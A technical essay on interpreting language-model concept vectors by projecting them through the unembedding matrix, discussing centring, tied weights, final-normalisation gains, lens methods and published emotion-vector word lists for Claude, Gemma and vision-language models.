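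Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use the same fact to stabilise training. They subtract the average row after every training step to stop the logits from growing too large. They also note that the average logit over the vocabulary is the dot product of the average row and the final vector. For a readout, the average score is therefore ū · v_c, which need not be zero. A negative score doesn't by itself mean that the concept vector makes a token less likely, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Once the rows are centred, the average score is zero, so a score's sign shows whether the token scores above or below average.

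Cosines behave differently because centring changes the length and direction of each row. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, the average row is (2, 1), and the concept vector is (0, 1).

| Token | Row | Dot product | Cosine | Centred row | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shame" | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.45 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| "guilt" | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "table" | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.71 |

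Each dot product falls by 1, so the order stays "shame", "guilt", "table". In the cosine ranking, centring changes the top word from "guilt" to "shame".

Centring the rows of the unembedding matrix leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for every possible final vector. Without centring, a cosine ranking depends partly on an offset that has no effect on those probabilities, which is a reason to centre the rows before using cosines. Yamagiwa and colleagues centre before normalising for a related reason. In GPT-2 small, part of each logit is the same whatever the input, and this part indicates how readily the model generates the token. Normalising the rows without centring them almost erased the differences between tokens in this part of the logit, whereas centring first preserved most of them.

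Centring the rows also helps to show which parts of a concept vector can influence the token list. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sorts the directions of the final vector by how widely the centred rows spread along them. A small component of the concept vector produces large differences between scores if it lies along a direction where the rows spread widely, but even a large component hardly affects the ranking if all the rows have nearly the same coordinate in its direction. The token list therefore gives some parts of the concept vector far more weight than others, regardless of their role in the earlier layers.

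### When one matrix does two jobs

In a tied model, a high score for "guilt" can mean that the concept vector would push the model towards writing "guilt", that it resembles the input embedding for "guilt", or both. The readout can't distinguish these cases because the dot product is the same in each.

This ambiguity affects GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2 27B, two of the three models in the genre and emotion studies. Outsiders can't check whether the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is tied, because its weights are closed. Gemma 3 and the small SmolLM2 models are also tied, according to *Kronecker Embeddings*. Lopardo and colleagues report that OLMo 3, like OLMo 2, has separate matrices.

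There is less reason to tie the input and output matrices in larger models, because these matrices hold a smaller share of the parameters. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that they hold 73.4 percent of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, an untied family. At 2.8 billion parameters, the share is 9.2 percent, so tying would save less than 5 percent of the parameters.

Gemma has kept tied weights even at larger sizes. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The documentation for Meta's fairseq2 software library lists four of them, including the largest, all with tied embeddings and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. It also lists a soft cap of 30 on the final logits, which compresses large logits without changing their order and so doesn't affect a ranking. The documentation leaves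 out the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which, according to the report, has a different design for images and sound.

Lopardo and colleagues studied whether a single matrix used for both embedding and unembedding ends up more like an input matrix or an output matrix. They compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, a tied one from February 2024 and an untied one from July 2024. The runs used the same architecture but different versions of the training corpus.

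Separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, so comparing their vectors directly would be meaningless. Lopardo and colleagues therefore used least squares to find the linear map that brings one matrix's token vectors as close as possible to the other's. They then measured the cosine between each token's two vectors and averaged over tokens. They did the same for GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has tied weights, and Pythia 2.8B, which has untied weights. Both models were trained on the Pile.

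| Matrices compared after linear alignment | OLMo-1B runs | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix looks more like an output matrix. This also holds when the alignment can only rotate the vectors, with 0.669 against 0.420 for OLMo and 0.507 against 0.376 for GPT-Neo and Pythia.

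Lopardo and colleagues ran a second test, which needs no alignment. For each token, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each matrix and counted how many were the same. The tied OLMo matrix shared 73 percent of its neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50 percent with the untied input matrix. For Qwen3, where they compared the tied 4B model with the untied 8B model, the figures were 71 and 37 percent. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, they were only 41 and 37 percent. Pythia's input and output matrices shared 61 percent with each other, so differences between the two model families probably hide much of the effect of tying in that comparison.

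Lopardo and colleagues attribute the result to how training changes the shared matrix. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each number to reduce the prediction error. A shared matrix receives one gradient from its use at the input and another from its use at the output. The output gradient comes directly from the prediction error, while the input gradient must pass back through the whole network. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, the output role supplied about 70 percent of the total gradient size over the first 1,000 steps.

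To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained another copy with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384 without the multiplication, and similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and each condition had only one training run. The experiment supports the gradient explanation but doesn't show that the imbalance accounts for most of the resemblance.

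Tying also seems to make early layers harder to decode. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first passes each layer's vector through a learned linear map and offset. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's final ones, where zero means identical distributions. At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied one. It was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo (tied) against 7 for Pythia (untied), and about 25 for Qwen3-4B (tied) against 12 for Qwen3-8B (untied). The Qwen3 models also differ in size, so that gap is harder to interpret.

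In GPT-Neo (32 layers) and Qwen3-4B (36 layers), the gap began to close around layer 10. A centroid taken two-thirds of the way through either model would lie well past that point, so these results don't suggest that tying makes readouts at that depth less accurate. If anything, the tied matrix's resemblance to untied output matrices makes it more reasonable to interpret a tied model's scores as effects on its output. But the matrix's rows are still the vectors that the model receives as input, whichever role did more to shape them.

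### Echoes of the source texts

The readout for guilt could contain "guilt" because the model has detected the emotion in the stories, or because the stories use words such as "ashamed" and "apologised", whose embeddings are similar to the one for "guilt". A word count would reveal the second kind of pattern without using the network's layers.

We can see how such an echo arises by applying the whole procedure to the input embeddings, before any layer runs. Let e_s be the embedding of token s, p_c(s) its average share of the tokens in stories of category c, and p(s) its average share across all categories. The concept vector is then

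v_c(0) = Σ_s (p_c(s) − p(s)) e_s,

and the score of token t is

u_t · v_c(0) = Σ_s (p_c(s) − p(s)) (u_t · e_s).

A token scores highly if its row is similar to the embeddings of words that are unusually common in that category, even if the token itself never appears in the texts. Suppose "ashamed" makes up 0.3 percent of the tokens in guilty stories and 0.1 percent on average, and "apologised" makes up 0.2 percent against 0.1. If the row for "guilt" has dot products of 0.5 and 0.3 with their embeddings, and 0 with all the others that differ in frequency, "guilt" scores 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0013. An unrelated word scores 0. Hollowell's hand-check makes it unlikely that the emotion word scores highly because the stories repeat it, but it doesn't rule out that related words in the stories raise its score.

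Tying the weights sets u_t equal to e_t, so the similarities in the formula are those between the embeddings. Each over-represented word then also raises its own score, because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. In the untied models that Lopardo and colleagues studied, the average cosine between a token's input embedding and its output row was 0.012 for OLMo-1B and −0.001 for Pythia 2.8B. A word's embedding in those models does almost nothing to directly promote the same word in the output, so any such effect would have to come from the layers.

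Because the residual stream is a running sum, the concept vector at layer l is the embedding term v_c(0) plus the centred contributions of the layers up to l. Without normalisation before the projection, each token's score is therefore exactly the sum of a part from the embeddings and a part from the layers.

The embeddings' direct contribution may be small by the layer where a researcher takes the centroid. Hollowell reports that the average length of activations in Gemma 2 27B grows from about 940 after the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31. This suggests that later contributions dominate. However, these lengths include the shared offset that centring removes, so the proportions could differ for concept vectors. The layers can also copy information about the current word. In *From Tokens to Words*, activations matched the whole word's input embedding best in the middle layers, even though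 that embedding had never entered the network. A small direct contribution from the embeddings would therefore not rule out an echo.

Hollowell measured how much of the emotion structure in Gemma 2 27B is available from the embeddings alone. The baseline used the same stories and neutral dialogues as the main study. Hollowell looked up each token's input embedding instead of running the model, then pooled, centred and cleaned the vectors as before, computing the neutral components from the dialogues' embeddings. Word order has no effect on the result, so "she forgave him" and "him forgave she" would give the same vector.

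To compare these vectors with those from layer 31, Hollowell computed the cosine between every pair of the 171 emotions in each set. This gives two tables of similarities, and the cosine between the tables measures how alike the geometries are. The other main measures are the correlations between the first principal component of the emotion vectors and human ratings of valence, and between the second component and ratings of arousal, for the 45 emotions that have ratings.

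| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of geometry to layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the geometry is therefore present before the first layer runs. The value of 0.882 is almost the same as the average for the first twelve layers, 0.887. The families of emotions are also similar. When Hollowell sorted the embedding-only vectors into ten groups, their agreement with the layer-31 groups was 0.481, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. The sorting algorithm starts from random positions, so even repeated sortings of the layer-31 vectors differed, with agreement of 0.686 on average and 0.467 at worst.

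Arousal is the main exception. The cleaning step accounts for part of its low baseline, since the correlation without cleaning is 0.282. But the uncleaned layer-31 vectors reach 0.619, so the layers still add a great deal. Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct its representation of arousal. Valence is in between, since word choice alone gives a moderate correlation and the layers strengthen it.

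These results don't show that layer 31 merely repeats the embeddings. The two could have similar geometries because both reflect the emotions in the stories, the embeddings through the stories' vocabulary and layer 31 through a fuller representation of what happens in them. But similar vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are, on their own, weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

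The baseline suggests a simple control for readouts, which is to project the embedding-only concept vectors through the same unembedding matrix and compare each emotion's token list with the one from layer 31. Tokens near the top of both lists could come from the stories' vocabulary. Tokens that rank high only at layer 31 need some contribution from the layers. In an untied model, the researcher should score the embedding-only vectors against the input embeddings instead, because the unembedding rows may be almost unrelated to the input embeddings and would hide the vocabulary's influence.

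Hollowell's published baseline compares geometries and doesn't include this comparison of token lists. We can't infer similar token lists from similar geometry. If we rotated all 171 concept vectors in the same way, every cosine between them would stay the same, so the similarity of geometry would still be 1. But their dot products with the unembedding rows would change, and the token lists could become meaningless.

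Something like this separation occurs within Gemma 2 27B. The geometry at layers 12 to 21 has an average similarity of 0.898 to the geometry at layer 31. Yet when Hollowell projected the vectors from layer 21, this time with the final normalisation, the median rank of an emotion's own word was about 20,200 out of 256,000. A direct echo of the embeddings should be easiest to see in early layers, before the network has added much to them, so this result counts against the simplest version of the echo explanation for those words. Later layers may still turn the vocabulary of the stories into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

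## Which layer should be read, and should the final normalisation be applied?

Hollowell multiplied the emotion vectors directly by the unembedding matrix to make the word lists for layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, but applied the final normalisation to the same vectors first when tracking the rank of each emotion's own word across layers. The decoded words depend heavily on whether the normalisation is applied, and also on the layer.

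### What the normalisation does to a ranking

Gemma's final normalisation is RMSNorm, which has two parts. It first divides the vector by its root-mean-square size,

r(x) = √((x_1² + x_2² + … + x_d²) / d),

and then multiplies each dimension i by a learned gain g_i:

norm(x)_i = g_i x_i / r(x).

With gains of 1 and 10, for example, the vector (3, 4) has r = 3.54 and becomes about (0.85, 11.3).

The division rescales every token's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The gains can. It makes no difference whether they multiply the concept vector v or the token's row, so the normalised score is

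u_t · norm(v) = (g ⊙ u_t) · v / r(v),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the same rearrangement and treat g ⊙ u_t as the token's effective row. Whether to normalise is therefore a choice between two sets of rows, u_t and g ⊙ u_t.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries and adds a learned bias b at the end. The bias contributes u_t · b to the score of token t whatever the concept vector is, so it would push the same tokens up every category's list. Centring the activations doesn't remove this effect, because LayerNorm adds the bias afterwards. Jorgensen and colleagues avoided this in GPT-2 XL by using the plain inner product.

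### The evidence from word lists

When Hollowell normalised the layer-31 vectors before projecting them, the list for "angry" stayed clean and the one for "calm" arguably improved. But "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", fragments filled the list for "sad", and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with fragments not clearly related to the emotion. Hollowell concludes that the direct projection should be used for difference vectors and the normalised one for real activations.

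The largest gains in Gemma 2 27B are about 82. Suppose that one dimension had a gain of 82 and the other 4,607 had a gain of 1, and that the entries of the vector and the rows were of similar size in every dimension. Each dimension's contribution to the variance of the scores grows with the square of its gain, and 82² is 6,724, so that one dimension would affect the ranking more than all the others combined. Only the ratios between gains matter, so if every gain were 82, the ranking would be the same as without gains. Hollowell gives the range of the gains but not how many are large, so we can't tell how close Gemma is to the extreme case.

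Normalising doesn't always spoil the list. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both images and text. They followed the averaging, centring and cleaning steps of the Claude study at about the same relative depth, then passed the vectors through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The top tokens generally described the right emotion, even for vectors from photographs of faces, which contain no emotion words. But they illustrate this with selected tokens from one model and don't show a direct projection for comparison. Their models may also have more even normalisation gains than Gemma 2 27B.

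### What adding the vector does to the logits

Neither paper derives which set of rows better predicts a concept vector's effect on the output. The derivation below needs only the formula for RMSNorm.

Let h be a real activation after the last layer. The logit of token t is

z_t = (g ⊙ u_t) · h / r(h).

Now add εv to h, where ε is a small number. The numerator grows by ε (g ⊙ u_t) · v. The denominator changes too, because h + εv can be longer or shorter than h. To first order it grows by a fraction ε (h · v) / |h|². Combining the two gives

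change in z_t ≈ ε [ (g ⊙ u_t) · v / r(h) − z_t (h · v) / |h|² ].

The first term ranks the tokens in the same order as the normalised readout. The second shrinks every existing logit by the same percentage, or stretches it if v points away from h, and is zero if v is perpendicular to h. This second term is often small. If the added vector is a tenth as long as h and has a cosine of 0.1 with it, every logit shrinks by 1 percent, so a logit of 20 loses 0.2 and a logit of 5 loses 0.05.

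In a small example, the gains are 1 and 10 and the concept vector is (1, 0.5). The last two columns omit the common factor ε / r(h).

| Token | Row | Direct score | Gain-weighted score | Effect when h = (4, −8) | Effect when h = (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guilt" | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| "lish" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | −3 |

The state (4, −8) is perpendicular to the concept vector, so the logits change in proportion to the gain-weighted scores. The fragment "lish" therefore gains more than "guilt", which is the opposite of the order the direct score gives. The state (4, 8) has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept vector and already gives "lish" a high logit, so the second term is large enough to make "guilt" gain more.

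The direct projection measures how well the vector aligns with the token rows, while the gain-weighted one is usually closer to the vector's effect on the logits. As stated in the previous section, adding v changes a logit by exactly u_t · v, but this holds only if v is added after the normalisation, and activations come from before it. Hollowell takes the "direct effects" that Sofroniew and colleagues report to mean the plain product with the unembedding matrix, though read literally, the phrase would include any gains that Claude has.

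Hollowell argues that the lists are bad because a difference vector lacks the baseline variance that stabilises the gains in a real activation. But dividing by r(h) scales every dimension by the same factor, so a gain of 82 carries the same relative weight with or without a baseline. A baseline could help only through the second term of the derivation, for instance if h itself were concentrated in the high-gain dimensions.

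Hollowell's explanation is easy to test by putting the baseline back. One would normalise and project the centroid m_c and the overall mean m separately, then subtract the mean's logits from the centroid's. Since m_c = m + v, the difference is exactly how adding v to m would change the logits if m were a final-layer state. The subtraction also cancels the LayerNorm bias. If the lists for Gemma improved, that would support the explanation.

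The direct projection might give better words for at least two other reasons, even though it is further from the effect on the logits. One is that the derivation applies to the end of the network, while 14 more layers follow layer 31. Those layers may rewrite the high-gain dimensions before the gains multiply them, in which case the problem should disappear for vectors from the last layer.

Gemma also has tied weights, so the row u_t is the token's input embedding, but the model scores the token with g ⊙ u_t. The direct projection therefore measures resemblance to the input embeddings. Including the gains partly separates this resemblance from the vector's push towards writing the word. Hollowell's lists are cleaner, possibly because the vectors still resemble the embeddings of emotion words. If so, the lists describe the vectors well but are weaker evidence about what the vectors would make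 Gemma write. I would print both lists and use the gain-weighted one for any claim about output.

### Traps when loading the weights

A researcher can apply the gains without intending to. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, folds the final gains into the unembedding matrix by default when it loads a model. Each row is then already g ⊙ u_t, so code that looks like a direct projection gives the gain-weighted ranking. Two researchers could therefore run the same code on the same model and get different lists because their loading settings differed. Hollowell turned this processing off.

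Folding the gains into the output matrix also makes a tied model look untied, because the input embedding matrix doesn't contain them. A researcher who then exports the gains separately and multiplies the vector by them applies them twice.

Gemma's files store each gain as w, and the model multiplies by 1 + w. Hollowell reports stored values from about −1.10 to 81.50 for the final normalisation, so the actual gains run from about −0.10 to 82.50. Using w by mistake hardly affects the largest gains, but it turns a gain of 1 into 0, which deletes the dimension, and a gain of 0.4 into −0.6, which reverses its sign. A common test for the 1 + w form is whether the stored values average close to zero. This test fails for Gemma's final normalisation because the stored values are large, so Hollowell recommends checking the architecture instead.

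An easy way to catch both mistakes is to compute the logits by hand from the last-layer activation for an ordinary sentence and check that the tokens rank in the same order as in the model's own output.

Hollowell also got invalid values at layer 31 when using the 16-bit format float16, but bfloat16, which covers a much wider range of numbers, worked. In a spot check on 40 stories per emotion, every bfloat16 vector had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with its 32-bit counterpart, so rounding probably has little effect on the top of the lists.

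### Where the words become readable

To find out how readability changes with depth, Hollowell scored all 256,000 tokens against each emotion's vector at each of the 46 layers and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word. These scores included the final normalisation, because Hollowell wanted to keep a real step between the residual stream and the logits. The median rank was between about 20,000 and 24,000 in the worst layers and then fell abruptly:

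| Layer | Median rank of the emotion's own word | Position in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 20,200 | top 7.9 percent |
| 22 | about 23,700 | top 9.3 percent |
| 23 | about 5,400 | top 2.1 percent |
| 24 | about 3,900 | top 1.5 percent |

Hollowell defines the onset of readability as the first layer where the median rank is below 10,000. This is layer 23, halfway through the network.

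"Readable" overstates these ranks, because a word in 3,900th place would not appear in any list that a researcher prints. "Unreadable" is also too strong for layer 21, since a random order would give a median rank of 128,000. Some of the improvement over chance may come from emotion words scoring well for emotional stories in general. Comparing the rank of "guilty" under its own vector with its rank under the other 170 would show how much is specific to guilt. The measure also counts only one word per emotion, so a list headed by "remorse" and "shame" would get no credit if "guilty" ranked low.

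To check whether common words become readable at earlier layers than rare ones, Hollowell regressed each emotion's onset layer on the frequency of its word in English. Frequency explained about 2 percent of the variation in onset with a rank threshold of 1,000, and about 7 percent with a threshold of 100. The most frequent third of the words became readable around the same layers as the rest.

The vectors' geometry changes in the same part of the network. Its similarity to the geometry at layer 31 is about 0.90 through layers 12 to 21, reaches 0.98 by layer 26, and averages 0.999 across layers 27 to 34. The average overlap between each emotion's five nearest neighbours and its neighbours at layer 31 also rises, from 0.59 in layers 12 to 21 to 0.95 in layers 27 to 34. Because these measurements don't use the unembedding matrix, they suggest that the network reorganises its representation of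 emotion here, and that the jump in readability isn't only an artefact of the lens. But Hollowell found the two changes together in only one model.

If the normalisation's gains damage the lists at layer 31, they may also hide words at layer 10 that a direct projection would find. With the plain inner product, Jorgensen and colleagues got "fists" and "roaring" for sports as early as layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, possibly as an echo of the stories' own words. A direct-projection sweep of Gemma would show whether its early layers produce similar words.

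Layer 31 is a reasonable choice for Gemma 2 27B, but not clearly the best. The geometry of the vectors is almost the same from layer 27 to layer 40. However, Hollowell got visibly cleaner token lists by projecting directly from a later layer, with "tenderness" first for "loving" and "sadness" first for "sad". This is possible because the vectors can turn towards the rows of the unembedding matrix while keeping their positions relative to one another.

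Reading the last layers has drawbacks. The similarity to layer 31 falls to 0.949 on average over layers 41 to 45, and the average length of the activations drops from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43, the only large decrease in the network. Layer 43 must be cancelling part of the residual stream. Hollowell attributes the drop to the final normalisation, but that runs only after the last layer, so it can't be the direct cause. The last layers also have to prepare the next token, which may be "the" or a comma even in a story full of guilt. It therefore makes sense to compare several layers between the onset and the last few, and to be suspicious of words that appear in only one.

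### Why earlier layers decode badly

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to final-layer activations. According to *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, an online explainer from Oliver's Notes, earlier activations have a different typical length, lack offsets that later layers add, and in some models are in a different basis, which later layers rotate.

Mean-centred vectors avoid some of these problems. A vector's length doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, and subtracting the mean cancels any offset that a later layer adds equally to every category. The difference in basis remains, as does any later processing that depends on the content. For example, a layer might turn "this character did something wrong" into "guilt", and rotating the unembedding rows could not do the same for earlier layers.

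### Lenses that account for the remaining layers

The tuned lens, which Lopardo and colleagues used to compare tied and untied models, replaces each activation x with A x + b before the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The matrix A and offset b are trained for each layer to make the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Oliver's Notes warn that the learned translation can hide a real change between layers that the plain lens would reveal.

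The published training procedure uses ordinary activations, as did Lopardo and colleagues. Those results don't establish how well the tuned lens works on averaged differences. Anyone who tries it should leave out b, because

(A m_c + b) − (A m + b) = A v.

If b is kept, it adds the same vector to every concept vector. That vector could easily be larger than the concept vectors and bring back the identical lists that centring removed. Even without b, the training target is the next token, so a concept that the model uses only several sentences later may not show up.

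The geometric lens needs no training. It runs the model's remaining layers on the vector, leaving out everything attention would bring in from other positions, and reads the output. Its published demonstrations use ordinary activations from single prompts, such as one about the capital of France in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The model would never produce a concept vector on its own as an activation, and the remaining layers are not linear, so the result of running them on v would be hard to interpret. A researcher could instead run them on m_c and m separately and subtract the logits. But the lens will miss guilt if the model expresses it by having later words attend back to the guilty passage.

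The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is a more natural fit for difference vectors. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For this lens, a researcher computes how the final-layer activations respond to small changes at layer l, including the activations at later positions in the text, and averages over many texts and positions. The result is a d × d matrix J. With the gains included, the score of a token is

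s(t) = (g ⊙ u_t) · (J v).

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the gain-weighted projection described earlier. The lens can take v unmodified because J describes responses to changes, and v is the change from the average to one category. Murphy and Brostow estimated the matrices for most of their language models from 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. They used the lens to give each word a vector and to steer models with that vector, but did not use it to read averaged activations.

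Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied the lens to a difference between averages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. For each of 31 languages, they averaged Qwen3-32B's activations when it answered as its usual assistant self and subtracted the average when it played roles such as a hacker, a shaman or a prisoner. At layer 32, halfway through the model, projecting the resulting vector directly gave nothing interpretable in any language. The top tokens for English included "-pill", the Dutch "maken" (to make) and a Chinese phrase for "contributes to".

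With the Jacobian lens, each vector was first approximated as a sum of a few tokens' vectors. The first token chosen was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. These words suit an assistant that gives advice, although it would be hard to guess "assistant" from "subsidies".

Ranking the whole vocabulary by score, the closest equivalent to an ordinary readout, was noisier. "Assistance" appeared among the top ten tokens in 21 languages and "support" in 17. The lowest ten included the Chinese word for "eternal" in 27 languages, which could reflect the literary style of role-play, but also the German "Erotische" in 28. The top token was a comma for Javanese and an invisible soft hyphen for Burmese. Vectors from languages with less text on the web also tended to be shorter, which fits the earlier expectation that short concept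 vectors give less reliable lists.

Averaging the Jacobians has a cost too. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average can behave quite differently from the Jacobian for any single text. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors:

|J v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the response, ρ_τ(v) measures how consistent it is across later positions, and ρ_c(v) measures how consistent it is across texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average response of 10 but consistencies of 0.5 and 0.2 has a strength of 1. The lens therefore gives more weight to properties that persist through a passage and have similar effects across texts, such as the passage's topic. The effects of an emotion that shows up as apologies in one story and as silence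 in another could largely cancel out.

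## How well do the readouts name the concept?

In the published examples, the top words usually fit the concept. But researchers have published only a small share of their word lists and have mostly judged the fit by eye. Nearly all the evidence concerns emotions. The rest comes from the three story genres in GPT-2 XL and from vectors for risk and safety in a Gemma 3 model.

### Twelve emotions in Claude and Gemma

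Sofroniew and colleagues printed the top and bottom five tokens for 12 of the 171 emotions they studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that the vectors "typically" favour tokens related to the emotion, but don't give a score. The printed lists support this. The top five for "angry" are "anger", "angry", "rage", "fury" and "fucking", and those for "inspired" are "inspired", "passionate", "passion", "creativity" and "inspiring". The list for "calm" is probably the weakest, since someone who saw only "leis", "relax", "thought", "enjoyed" and "amusing" might guess that the label was "entertained".

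Hollowell printed lists for the same 12 emotions in Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 to the same design. Hollowell then checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions by hand, and two of the 300 failed. One implied the character's exasperation without showing it, and the other was meant to show someone perplexed but showed guilt. Hollowell was the only checker, but even if the true error rate were several times higher, a few dozen mislabelled stories would hardly change an average over 1,200. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to be the cause of Gemma's poorer lists.

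| Emotion | Top five in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Top five in Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Proud | "proud" (twice), "pride", "prid", "trium" | "proud", "proudly", "prou", "proudest", "beaming" |
| Nervous | "nerv", "nervous", "anx", "trem", "anxiety" | "anxiety" (three times), "nervousness", "nervously" |
| Guilty | "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame", "blamed" | "guilt", "carteles", "irée", a rare Korean syllable, "etl" |
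| Loving | "treas", "loved", a heart symbol, "treasure", "loving" | "goofy", "tenderness", a rare Chinese character, "corações", "licate" |
| Surprised | "incred", "shock", "stun", "stamm", a Chinese character for "shake" | "shock" (twice), two pictorial symbols, a Tibetan letter |

Some words appear more than once because the vocabulary has separate entries for the same word with or without a capital letter or leading space. For example, Gemma's list of five for "afraid" contains "panic" four times and "paranoia" once.

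Gemma's lists for "proud" and "nervous" are as good as Claude's. The biggest difference is in "guilty", where all five of Claude's tokens fit but only one of Gemma's does. One of Gemma's tokens that doesn't fit is "carteles", Spanish for "posters". Gemma's list for "loving" has two good tokens, "tenderness" and the Portuguese word for "hearts".

Hollowell finds that Gemma's readouts are clearest for negative, high-arousal emotions, such as anger, fear, anxiety, sadness and desperation, and least consistent for warm, positive ones ("inspired", "loving" and "calm"). The printed token lists only partly fit this pattern. Sadness is usually a low-arousal emotion, "proud" and "happy" are positive but have five fitting tokens each, and "guilty" is negative but has one of the worst lists. With only 12 emotions, two or three exceptions are enough to put the pattern in doubt.

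The comparison may also favour Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues chose which 12 emotions to print, while Hollowell reused those 12 and so couldn't pick the ones that worked best for Gemma. Sofroniew and colleagues may not have chosen the emotions for their token lists, since they used the same 12 in a separate test with everyday scenarios, such as a forgotten birthday for guilt. But all 12 are common, distinct emotions. Neither table includes "troubled", "upset" or "distressed", which have some of the shortest vectors in Gemma, so we would expect their readouts to be the worst.

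### The same emotions from stories and from faces

Xing and colleagues compared emotion vectors built from stories with ones built from photographs, in three models that process both text and images. They used 1,200 stories per emotion, and 3,000 photographs per emotion from AffectNet, a collection of labelled faces. For each photograph, they averaged the activations over all the positions that represent the image. An appendix gives the top and bottom four tokens for all six emotions in each model.

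The table shows the top three tokens for four of the emotions in two of the models, about two-thirds of the way through each. Words without quotation marks are translated from Chinese.

| Emotion | Qwen3-VL, stories | Qwen3-VL, faces | Ministral 3, stories | Ministral 3, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | "joyful", "playful", "mischief" | "smiles", "smiling", smile | "misch", "joy", "sunshine" | "smile", "smiles", "smiling" |
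| Disgust | "disgusting", poison, vomit | mouth, brow, uncomfortable | "vom", "disgust", "toilet" | "sour", "facial", "frown" |
| Anger | "angrily", insult, accuse | tough, domineering, hard-line | "impot", "fuck", "throw" | "angry", "discipline", "anger" |
| Surprise | "suddenly" (twice), "uddenly" | curious, surprised, "surprise" | "suddenly" (twice), "drop" | "dada", "nursery", "lub" |

The story vectors mostly give words for the emotion or its cause, while the face vectors often give words for what is visible in the image, such as a smile or a frown. Surprise is an exception. In all three models, its story vector gives versions of "suddenly", which writers use to introduce a surprise, but not "surprise" itself. The face vectors do give "surprise" in Qwen3-VL and in the third model, InternVL3.5.

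Halfway through the network, the face vectors decode to tokens that are further from the emotion. In both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the top two tokens for anger are the Chinese words for "suit" and "father and son". For surprise, the top four include "baby" in both models, along with "picture book" in Qwen3-VL and "cute" in InternVL3.5. Ministral 3's "dada" and "nursery" also relate to babies. The most likely explanation is that many of AffectNet's surprised faces are babies and many of its angry ones are men in suits, though Xing and colleagues don't test this. If so, these readouts describe the photographs correctly but don't name the emotion, as with the guilty stories set at night.

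A vector can pick out a concept even when its word list is poor. Xing and colleagues also used the face vectors to search about 4,000 new AffectNet photographs, ranking them by how closely their average activations matched each vector. Of the 50 best matches for Ministral 3's surprise vector, 56 percent were labelled as surprise, compared with about 12.5 percent expected by chance. Qwen3-VL's surprise vector did about equally well, at 58 percent, although only Qwen3-VL had a readable list, which included "surprise". The search isn't fully independent evidence, because the new photographs come from the same collection, and a vector that picked out babies would also find some of the surprised faces.

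These results also show that a readable list doesn't require tied weights. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 at this size both build on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which has separate input and output matrices, yet their story vectors still give clear words for fear and happiness. The two models are not independent tests, though, because they share a base model.

### Vectors for risk and safety

A related method compares a model with a retrained version of itself. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied why models sometimes learn more from extra training than the examples state. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B, which has tied weights, to choose the safe option in invented scenarios. The examples never said which option was safe, but the retrained model could report that it was cautious.

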